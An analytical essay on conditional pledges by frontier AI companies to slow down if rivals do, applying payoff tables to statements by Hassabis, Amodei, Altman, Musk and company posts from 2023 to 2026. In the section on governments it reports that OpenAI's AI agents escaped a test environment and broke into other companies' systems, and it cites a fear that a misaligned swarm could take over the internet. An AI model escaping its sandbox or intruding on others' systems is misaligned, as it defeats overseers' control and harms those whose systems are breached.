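# Conditional pledges by AI company leaders to slow down if their rivals do

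## What a conditional pledge is and when it could work

In AI governance, a conditional pledge is a frontier AI company's promise to slow or pause AI development if competitors it names or describes do the same. The frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and a few others. Several of their leaders have said that they would slow down if everyone else did.

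A conditional pledge is meant for a company that thinks the whole field is moving too fast but expects that, if it slows down alone, a rival will overtake it and the danger will remain. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition stating that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any single lab from slowing down by itself, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

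A conditional pledge binds only the companies that choose to make it, and only if their rivals slow down too. A unilateral commitment holds whatever competitors do, so a company that has promised never to train a certain kind of model must keep its word even while a rival trains one. A law binds companies that never agreed to it, and a state punishes those that break it. A treaty binds states, which then have to make their own companies comply.

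That escape clause protects the company, and it can also empty the promise. If company A will stop once B has stopped, and B will stop once A has stopped, both can keep their word to the letter and race forever. (An assurance contract, which binds its signatories only once enough of them have signed, is one way out of the circle.)

### Why companies that want to slow down keep racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of the problem. In it, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. In a disaster, every team gets 0. If the AI works, the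 winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and one of the *n* teams reduces its level of precaution, *s*, by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = μ/(*en*), so teams reduce their precautions to that level, or take full precautions if it exceeds 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is one in two with two teams and four in five with five. If the enmity falls by half, two teams take full precautions.

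At the bad equilibria, every team would be better off if all of them took full precautions, but no team can bring that about alone. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest agreements that would let the teams move away from the equilibrium, and a conditional pledge is an attempt at such an agreement.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied the same reasoning to companies. They argue that drug makers, who also gain from being early, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers already make them pay for much of the harm a bad product does, and that these pressures are weaker for AI. In their terms, a company "cooperates" when it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, and it can still compete in everything else. They admit that the argument requires at least a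 moderate first-mover advantage, which AI may or may not offer.

### Two payoff tables

Two imaginary frontier AI companies, A and B, can each stop a dangerous line of work or race ahead with it. The numbers below measure how good each outcome is for each company, in arbitrary units.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A races** | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

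Assurance game, or stag hunt:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 2 |
| **A races** | A 2, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

The two tables differ only in the payoff for racing alone, which is 4 in one and 2 in the other, but that difference is enough to change what a pledge can do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two companies, A and B, each choose whether to stop or race. If B stops, A gets 3 by stopping and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by stopping and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both stopped. More trust doesn't help. If A thinks B will stop with probability *p*, A can expect 3*p* from stopping and 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1 from racing. Racing is better by exactly 1 for every value of *p*, even if A is certain that B will stop.

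In the assurance game, A still does better by racing if B races (1 against 0), but it now does better by stopping if B stops (3 against 2). The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, outcomes that neither company can improve on by changing course alone. In one both companies stop, and in the other both race. If B stops with probability *p*, the expected value to A is 3*p* from stopping and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from racing. A should therefore stop if it thinks B is more likely than not to stop. A lacks confidence that B will, and information can provide it.

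How much confidence A needs that B will stop depends on all four payoffs. If the lone stopper got 0.5 instead of 0, A would need only a one-in-three chance that B will stop. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper about states racing to superintelligence, Katzke and Futerman (2025) use a table in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and stopping alone 0. With those payoffs, stopping is the better choice if the chance that the rival will stop is above one in nine. This is why they think a deal could work even if the checks on a rival were far from perfect.

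In the prisoner's dilemma, a conditional pledge needs enforcement, meaning something that changes the payoffs. A penalty of 2 on a company that races while the other keeps its promise cuts its payoff from 4 to 2, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance game. Any penalty above 1 also makes keeping the promise the better choice when the other company keeps its own.

Another option is to bind A to copy whatever B does. B then gets 3 if both stop and 1 if both race, so it stops. Katzke and Futerman call this a conditional commitment device. It works only if B believes A is bound, since an unbound A would race once B stopped and get 4. They consider a public statement a relatively weak device because a company stakes only its credibility on it.

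The tables also show when a unilateral commitment makes sense. If A credibly promises to stop whatever happens, a B with assurance-game payoffs will stop too, and A gets its 3 without setting a condition. A B with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs will race and leave A with 0. The condition in a conditional pledge therefore protects A if it has misjudged B. Sometimes a company can do without that protection. Dziuda and her colleagues find, in a 2026 model described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a firm can gain from a credible commitment to slower, safer development.

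Real companies choose repeatedly, which makes the prisoner's dilemma less severe. A company that races alone gets its payoff of 4 only until the other notices. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds a slowly rising safety threshold. If both firms start at that threshold and see each other's capability immediately, they can sustain a slower pace whenever it is more profitable for both than racing. Each firm stays slow because the other would resume racing if it sped up, so no court is needed to enforce the slower pace.

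Secrecy weakens that threat. If firms can hide new models for a while, a firm that cheats builds a lead that lasts even after its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range of risk, restraint collapses if firms can hide models for longer than a certain time.

For a pledge to work, each company needs to know whether the other is keeping its promise, and early enough to react. This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but their model deals with information about capability. With μ and *e* at 1, two teams face a one-in-two chance of disaster when nobody knows anyone's capability and two in three when everybody does. The teams choose once and cannot respond to each other, so the leader learns only how closely its rival is following, and a close rival gives it a reason to cut corners.

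### Which table a company is in

Newspapers and many advocates of racing assume that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list four assumptions behind this view as applied to states: very powerful AI is feasible soon, whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, it matters greatly who that is, and some rival is already racing. They doubt both that the advantage would be decisive and that a rival is already racing. If coming first is worth less, a company also gains less by racing while its rivals slow down.

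The other important belief is about how dangerous racing is. A 2026 LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a simple rule. If a joint pause is worth 0, winning safely is worth *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*D*, then racing alone against a paused rival has an expected value of (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, where *q* is the probability that the racer's own AI ends in catastrophe. This is worse than a joint pause when *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). Someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good should see an assurance game when the risk is above 10%, and someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad should see one above 1%. The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race.

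The rule probably makes the switch look too easy in one respect. The *q* that matters is the risk a company runs when it races *alone*, and with its rival standing still it might take more care than in a close contest. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on restraint between countries, allows for this. Its illustrative chances of catastrophe are 10% if both hold back, 20% if one races and 40% if both do. The payoffs come to 2.5 for cooperation, 1.0 for a race and 3.2 for a lone racer, which is a prisoner's dilemma in spite of the frightening numbers. If the lone racer's risk were above 34% and nothing else changed, the same formula would give an assurance game. An executive's overall estimate of the chance of disaster therefore doesn't settle which table the company is in. (The rule errs the other way too, since it values a pause at nothing, and a company that pauses for a year may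 still collect most of the prize afterwards.)

Neither table applies when the risk is low enough. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model then earn more if both race than if both slow down, so they have no shared interest in a pledge to slow down. At middle levels of risk, both racing and restraint are stable, and slowing down against a rival that never does can reduce the leader's profit only slightly. In one example, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. At high risk, it is no longer stable for both firms to race, because the leader gains from a short slowdown even if its rival keeps racing. These firms care only about their own profits, and restraint would be easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

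Leaders who look at the same evidence can still disagree about the table, because they differ on *q*, on the value of winning, and on how much they personally stand to gain. One commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that, for an individual decision-maker, fast progress might mean the difference between dying of old age and living indefinitely. The post's author replied that heads of AI labs, unlike most people in government, may well take this into account.

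Whether a rival would match a pause also depends on its position in the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to race when racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the winner takes all and there is little doubt that superintelligence is feasible, the paper's formulas imply that two level rivals would each prefer to match the other's pause if losing control is at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If one is clearly ahead (0.2 on the model's scale), the leader prefers to match a pause however small the harm from losing control, while the state behind does so only if that ratio is at least about 3.6. The model is about governments, but a company in third place could easily reason like the state that is behind.

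One such disagreement is enough to make a pledge fail. If A has the assurance-game payoffs and B has the prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, B races whatever A does, so A races too, and A's sincere promise to slow down never takes effect. Suspicion alone can also make a pledge fail. Suppose both companies have assurance-game payoffs, but each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other does not. Each then sees at most a 40% chance that the other will stop, which is below the 50% it needs to stop itself, so both race even though both want the pause. Askell and colleagues describe the same effect, saying that when companies see the risks differently, the cautious ones expect the incautious ones to take advantage of them.

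Someone drafting a conditional pledge will rarely know whether the other side faces a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues note that every change to payoffs and probabilities that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse, so it is safer to draft for the prisoner's dilemma.

### The seven parts of a complete pledge

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, includes an agreed pause among the ways in which AI companies could work together, and leaves the structure of a formal agreement to further work. The tables give a fair idea of what it has to contain. "We will slow down if our competitors do" names no competitors and does not say what slowing down would be. Askell and colleagues warn that under an unclear agreement there may be no bright line between keeping it and breaking it, so the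 other side cannot tell when to respond. A complete pledge states seven things:

1. Parties: the companies that make the promise, and those whose restraint it depends on. A capable rival left off the list can still take the lone racer's payoff.
2. Restricted act: the work that stops or slows, in terms that an engineer at A and an engineer at B would apply in the same way.
3. Trigger: the event that starts the restraint once the pledge is in force.
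4. End: the date or condition that releases everyone, so that no party has to guess when the others will restart.
5. Verification: how each party establishes that the others are keeping the promise. This is what raises *p*, and it has to work faster than a cheat can build a lasting lead.
6. Adjudicator: the person or body that decides whether the trigger has occurred and whether someone has broken the promise. Without one, each company judges its own case.
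7. Consequence of breach: what a company loses by racing while the others hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that has to be more than 1.

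## Judging what company leaders have said

In 2023 the heads of Google, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic declined to back a six-month pause. By September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind were publicly agreeing that AI development should slow down. None of the statements quoted below has all seven parts of a complete pledge. Their exact words matter because newspapers and campaigners have repeatedly reported them as stronger than they were.

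### The refusals of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model at the time. Elon Musk signed the letter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026).

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, would not commit to pausing AI development. Asked on the podcast *Hard Fork* why he couldn't just email his engineers and tell them to stop, he replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He saw "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved" (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*).

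Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not sign either. Hassabis has since explained that the whole world, including China, had to stop, but only the signatories would have done so, and nobody would have monitored them. He also thought a long moratorium could make matters worse, because chips and data centres would keep improving and far more people would own enough computing power to join the race when it ended.

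Amodei (2026) gives a different reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

OpenAI had come closest to proposing a collective slowdown. A month before the letter, as Mollman noted, OpenAI wrote that the leading developers might one day have to agree on how fast they could increase the computing power used to create new models. This did not commit OpenAI to anything. The letter said in response that the time for such an agreement had come.

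Pichai and Hassabis both objected that others would carry on. That is a good reason to refuse a pause that binds only those who agree to it, but a conditional pledge would address the objection, and neither man offered one. The letter also specified which systems the pause would cover (those more powerful than GPT-4) and how long it would last (at least six months). No leader quoted below has specified either for a joint pause.

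### A demand for the plainest possible pledge

A campaign group called Stop the AI Race turned the leaders' objection into a demand. In September 2025 it protested at Google DeepMind and asked Hassabis to commit publicly to stopping if every other AI lab in the world, including those in China, also stopped. On 21 March 2026 it marched in San Francisco from Anthropic's office to those of OpenAI and xAI, and on 11 July from OpenAI to Anthropic. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported dozens of protesters outside Anthropic in March. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, put the July crowd in the low hundreds.

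The Stop The AI Race campaign wants the head of every major AI lab to "publicly commit to pausing frontier model development" if every other major lab in the world "credibly does the same". When it announced its March protest, the campaign added that independent auditors would ensure compliance (Stop The AI Race, 2026).

Sloan joined the July march because he was impressed that it had an actual objective companies could conceivably meet. The demand also doesn't require any company to go first, which removes the excuse Pichai gave in 2023. But it doesn't define which labs are major or what counts as frontier model development. It is also circular in the same way as A's and B's promises above, so every chief executive could agree to it and keep training models.

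The organisers seem to see the promise as a first step. Michael Trazzi, one of them, told Campbell's television station that "once we have everyone agreeing on this conditional pause, I think we can enforce" it.

### What Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos

Hassabis gave the campaign something close to the answer it wanted. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him in an interview whether he would advocate a pause if every other large AI company in the world were ready to stop building bigger models for a while, so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he said. The exchange appears in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the journalist Robert Wright's newsletter. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a summary of the interview, dates it to 20 January 2026, during the World Economic Forum's annual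 meeting in Davos.

Chang's question supplied nearly all the content of this "pledge", and it identified the parties and the restricted act only loosely. She asked whether Hassabis would advocate a pause, which is a smaller commitment than having Google DeepMind stop. He then added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the West was "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

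He objected to the 2023 letter because he believed that everyone would have to stop. He still believes that, but now says he would favour stopping if everyone did, so his position has moved less than the campaign's supporters might think. "Everyone" has to include Chinese companies, which he estimated in the same interview were perhaps only six months behind the frontier. His other worry from 2023, that chips would improve during a moratorium, also still applies. A pledge that he could sign would probably have to address the computing power that builds up before the moratorium ends.

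Hassabis and Amodei also appeared together at Davos that day, on a panel chaired by Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*. Hassabis said that a "slightly slower pace" might be good but would need some coordination. Amodei, who expected AI to overtake people within a year or two, said he preferred Hassabis's timeline of five to ten years. Minton Beddoes pointed out that Amodei could just slow down.

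Amodei said no, citing "geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He said it would be very hard to have an enforceable agreement with them. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the only rivalry left would be between him and Hassabis, which he was "very confident that we can work out".

The campaign has paraphrased this remark in two ways. In its March announcement, it wrote that Amodei told the audience he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible. When it announced its next march, Stop The AI Race (2026) wrote that he had said he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. The second version is fair, but the first is not a fair account of this exchange. Amodei does not mention a pause or offer to meet anyone, and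 his answer depends on a change in US export policy rather than on coordination between companies.

Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* misattributes a quote from the same panel. It credits Amodei with saying "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." The transcripts from the World Economic Forum and in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) attribute those words to Hassabis, who was replying to the suggestion that everyone should hope for AI to take a little longer. The error is small because Amodei had said much the same, but anyone who wants to hold a leader to his words should start from a transcript.

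### Anthropic's sentence of June 2026

The most quoted company statement on a conditional pause comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published on 4 June 2026. It is mostly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. Near the end, Favaro and Clark describe in one sentence what Anthropic itself would do, and each clause of that sentence limits the company's commitment.

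Anthropic's pledge begins "If such systems existed", meaning systems that would let developers verify that others around the world had actually stopped or slowed, and that would keep a bad actor from using the slowdown to jump ahead in secret. They do not exist. Anthropic promised research and other work towards building them, but the rest of the pledge requires nothing of the company until someone does. The condition is also very strict. With the assurance-game payoffs in the tables above, company A should stop as soon as it thinks B is more likely than not to stop, whereas Anthropic asks for something much closer to certainty.

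The next wording, "we expect that we would", is a forecast. If a company says this and then doesn't slow down, it has made a poor prediction or its circumstances have changed, but it hasn't broken a promise as it would have after saying "we will".

Anthropic expects to "slow down or temporarily pause", but doesn't say by how much or for how long. Because it expects to do one or the other, a modest slowdown would make the forecast true.

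The pledge depends on whether "other developers at or near the frontier also did so in a verifiable manner". Anthropic does not name these developers, but it writes elsewhere in the piece that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. If "near the frontier" is read broadly, a single company in fifth or sixth place could prevent the slowdown by refusing to join.

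Several people read more into the passage than this. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause", but the company had written that it would be good for the world to have the *option* of slowing or pausing. Sloan thought the sentence had a few extra clauses but still conveyed the spirit of the campaign's demand. That may well be true, but a company that wanted to carry on could use those clauses to justify doing so.

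Anthropic was at least candid about what is missing. It said that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, which are three of the seven parts, but it supplied none of them. It also explained why it would not stop alone. It said a pause by one lab is "achievable immediately" but would mostly change which lab is ahead, without starting the wider deliberation that the company thinks is needed.

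### Leaving the decision to governments

OpenAI took a different position two days before Anthropic's post. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for US federal legislation, it argued that democratic governments should make decisions about the pace of AI, rather than leaving them to "any one lab, company, or special interest group".

This suggests that OpenAI would accept a slowdown ordered by a government, though it is neither a pledge nor a refusal. It also gives the company a respectable reason to turn down a slowdown that companies arranged among themselves, but not a conclusive one, since a pledge by five companies is not a decision by any one of them. The weak point is that OpenAI left the decision to government without proposing a way to enforce a slowdown. It wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to evaluate the most capable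 models before release and to inform decisions about pace. The center could not have blocked a release, and if it missed its deadline, a developer could have gone ahead without penalty.

By late July OpenAI's tone had changed. Its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, and Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. On 29 July he told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials "the need to pace it as the models get more capable", Axios reported. On a podcast he said, more tentatively, that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare.

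That month's employee petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Its signatories included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Some signatories were much blunter than their employers. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

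Employees cannot commit their companies, so the statement is not a pledge. It still helps in judging one, because the people who would have to carry out a pause, and who would be the first to notice if their own company cheated, were publicly asking for one. The statement also increased the pressure on Washington, which was reluctant to pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). A company that would slow down only when the government told it to therefore had good reason to think that week that it would not have to.

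### 12 September 2026

Two days before Bessent spoke, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". On Saturday 12 September, the leaders of four companies said something similar within nine hours.

Amodei began at 10 a.m. Eastern time with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two things had persuaded him that investing in safety was no longer enough: AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's escaped agents had shown what a misaligned group of them might do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

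1. Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Frontier AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Amodei noted that some forms of this are legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

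Step 2 comes closest to a conditional pledge, though Amodei did not word it as one. He also specified that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and evaluators would confirm that they had.

How much extra time this could provide depends on China. Amodei hoped for "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. But he also wrote that the democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies' lead over authoritarian countries, since otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. If Hassabis's January estimate of a lead of about six months was still right in September, an agreement among Western companies could provide half a year at most. The other six to eighteen months would have to come from step 3, which the companies have the least control over.

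Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three company leaders quickly endorsed the essay. About an hour after it appeared, Musk, whose company SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, quoted it and wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that the details needed working through.

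Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a slowdown, though Berkowitz presents Musk's reply as a shock on the grounds that he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls. Musk kept building frontier models after signing, which suggests that a leader's signature is weak evidence that they will slow down.

Only Amodei vowed anything on 12 September, though Berkowitz also calls it the day when "industry moguls vowed to limit themselves". Amodei vowed to let evaluators in, which does not by itself slow a company down. In the posts Berkowitz quotes, the other three men agreed with an essay. None of them said his company would take even step 1 or named a condition under which it would slow down. Meta and Microsoft do not appear in Berkowitz's timeline, and he saw no comparable moment in China.

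### Would Anthropic still pause?

At the end of November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation. In it, he writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". This may be inconsistent with his company's position in June, when it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if others verifiably did.

Calling a pause "infeasible" is consistent with Anthropic's position in June, when it said that the necessary verification systems did not exist. A person can think a pause is impossible today and still expect to join one if it became possible.

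"Undesirable" is harder to reconcile with what Anthropic said in June. Amodei gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it is possible to build AI safely. If the June condition were met, Chinese developers would have verifiably stopped too, so the first reason would be much weaker. But AI would be just as beneficial, and just as possible to build safely, if every company were ready to pause. Taken at face value, the second and third reasons count against a pause even when the June condition is met.

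The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because slowing down is enough to satisfy "slow down or temporarily pause", and Amodei strongly favours slowing down. He may also have been thinking of an open-ended halt to all AI development, while Favaro and Clark wrote about a temporary halt at the frontier. But he wrote that he continues to think this, so he presumably thought it in June as well. Someone drafting a pledge should assume that Anthropic would sign a text about pacing, and should ask it directly whether it would sign one that contains the word "pause".

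In the same sentence of the November essay, Amodei makes another commitment, in brackets. If Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This commitment doesn't depend on what competitors do, and he does not soften it with "we expect", so its wording is stronger than anything in the June piece. But it takes effect only if the company's own beliefs change. Outsiders can't observe that change, and a company in the middle of a race has a strong incentive to put it off.

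### How the statements compare

In the table, "clear" means two companies would apply the words the same way, "vague" means the speaker mentioned the point but left it unsettled, and a dash means the speaker left it out. Saying that a pledge needs a trigger does not count as giving one, and neither does a circular promise to stop once the others have. Giving a purpose for the slowdown, such as letting regulation catch up, does not count as saying when it would end. The table omits the refusals of 2023 and the employees' statement because they contain no promises on behalf of any company.

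| Statement | Parties | Restricted act | Trigger | End | Verification | Adjudicator | Consequence of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the AI Race's demand | Vague | Vague | – | – | Vague | – | – |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Vague | Vague | – | – | – | – | – |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Clear | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, 2 June 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | Vague | – |
| Anthropic, 4 June 2026 | Vague | Vague | – | – | Vague | – | – |
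| Amodei, 12 September 2026 | Vague | Vague | – | – | Vague | – | – |
| Musk, Altman and Hassabis, 12 September 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Amodei, November 2026 ("we would stop") | Clear | Vague | Vague | – | – | – | – |

The last column and the column for how the restraint ends are both empty. The marchers' demand in San Francisco is about as complete as the best company statement on joint restraint. Amodei's September plan is the strongest of those rated "vague" on verification, because Anthropic has begun to let evaluators in, but there is not yet a limit on pace for them to check.

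The two entries marked "clear" are weaker than they look because they name few parties. In January Amodei named himself and Hassabis but left out OpenAI and everyone else. In November he named only his own company.

### Is it cheap talk?

Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make and go back on without losing anything. Wright accused Hassabis of it within days of Davos. In a passage that New Savanna quotes, he wrote that Hassabis had won applause online for "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected all the other players to agree any time soon.

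To see how strong this objection is, suppose that a pause would cost company A 100 units of profit and that A sees a 1% chance of every rival agreeing to one. Promising to join then has an expected cost of 1 unit, even if A fully intends to keep the promise. If the praise for promising is worth 2 units, A should make the promise. Each extra condition, such as worldwide agreement or a verification system that nobody has built, lowers the expected cost further.

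The campaign can reasonably reply that a company's expected loss from the promise rises as more companies make it. If B, C, D and E all make the same promise and A now sees a 30% chance of a joint pause, A's expected loss is 30. A chief executive who only wanted applause would start looking for a way out, which would also be informative. This is probably the best argument for collecting such statements one at a time, as the marchers want to.

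A statement on its own should do little to persuade a rival. Suppose, as before, that B sees only a 40% chance that A has assurance-game payoffs and would really stop. A now announces that it will stop if B does. A sincere A would certainly say this. If an insincere A would say it with probability *r*, B's confidence in A should rise to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6*r*). That is still 40% if *r* = 1, and it passes the 50% that B needs only if *r* is below two thirds. But an insincere A has a strong incentive to make the announcement, because in the prisoner's dilemma above it gets 4 if B believes it and stops, and only 1 if B races. B should therefore assume that *r* is close to 1, which leaves its confidence in A close to 40%.

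B would learn more from an act that an insincere company would avoid. David Sacks, a former Trump official, demanded such an act on 12 September, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, before any law required it. In a post that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that if they didn't, their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies that helped write them.

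Sacks's dare to stop alone is too hard a test of sincerity. A company that stops alone gets 0 in both payoff tables, so even a perfectly sincere one would fail. Sacks also argued, as others did, that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, which is a reason not to take the dare. Still, companies can do a lot short of stopping alone, and he was right to ask what they would do.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without asking anyone else to go first. A White House accord has since advocated similar steps for the whole industry. In November, Anthropic also delayed training its next model. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. These decisions required the companies to give something up, so they are better evidence than the posts of 12 September. They are weaker evidence about a joint pause, because a company might make any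 of them for its own reasons and still race if its rivals stopped.

The same week, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. According to Axios, OpenAI responded that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. In its June blueprint, OpenAI had also called for yearly independent audits under a federal law that would override state laws on the same risks.

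Both accounts could be true, since a company may sincerely prefer one federal rule to many state ones and also benefit while no federal rule exists. Bores's approach is still more practical for judging a leader's statement, because outsiders can often find out which bills a company is trying to block, but they can't know what its chief executive would do if all the competitors stopped.

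## Checking how earlier promises held up under competition

Outsiders can also look at how a company treated its earlier promises. OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing with a careful rival that was about to succeed, and it has never announced that this condition was met. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew the core of that promise in February 2026, when it expected the promise to become much harder to keep.

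How much a company's record should count depends on what the company had to give up to keep its promises. Suppose again that B sees a 40% chance that A has assurance-game payoffs and would really stop. A once kept a promise at great sacrifice, and B thinks that 90% of sincere companies would have done so, but only 30% of insincere ones. B's confidence should rise to 67%. If A gave up nothing by keeping the promise, both kinds of company would have kept it, and B learns nothing. If A withdrew the promise just before keeping it would have required a large sacrifice, which B might expect of 30% of sincere companies and 60% of insincere ones, B's confidence should fall to 25%. The percentages are only examples, but they show why B needs to find out whether A ever had to act on each promise and what A would have given up to keep it, rather than just count the promises kept and broken.

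### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, OpenAI worried that the last stretch of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for precautions. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project".

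This clause is stronger than anything company leaders said about a joint slowdown in 2026. OpenAI would have left the race and helped the winner without asking for anything in return. But the clause depended on a rival's success and did not require that rival to slow down. It would only have removed one competitor, giving the leading project less reason to cut corners. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with μ and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero if one of two teams drops out, because the other has no competitor left. If one of five drops out, it falls only from 80% to 75%.

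OpenAI planned to settle the specifics of its pledge in "case-by-case agreements" and gave only an example of a trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It did not say who would estimate that chance, who would decide whether the other project was safety-conscious, or whether assisting it meant lending staff, handing over chips or something else.

Suppose company A has made the same promise, and gives both itself and company B a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. B has met the example trigger, but A can deny that B will build AGI first. A can also decide that B is not careful enough to deserve help, and as B's competitor it has a strong incentive to think so.

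OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. In January 2026 Amodei expected AI to overtake people within a year or two, so anyone who shared his forecast and thought Anthropic was ahead could have argued that the clause applied. OpenAI could have rejected every step of that argument without breaking its pledge.

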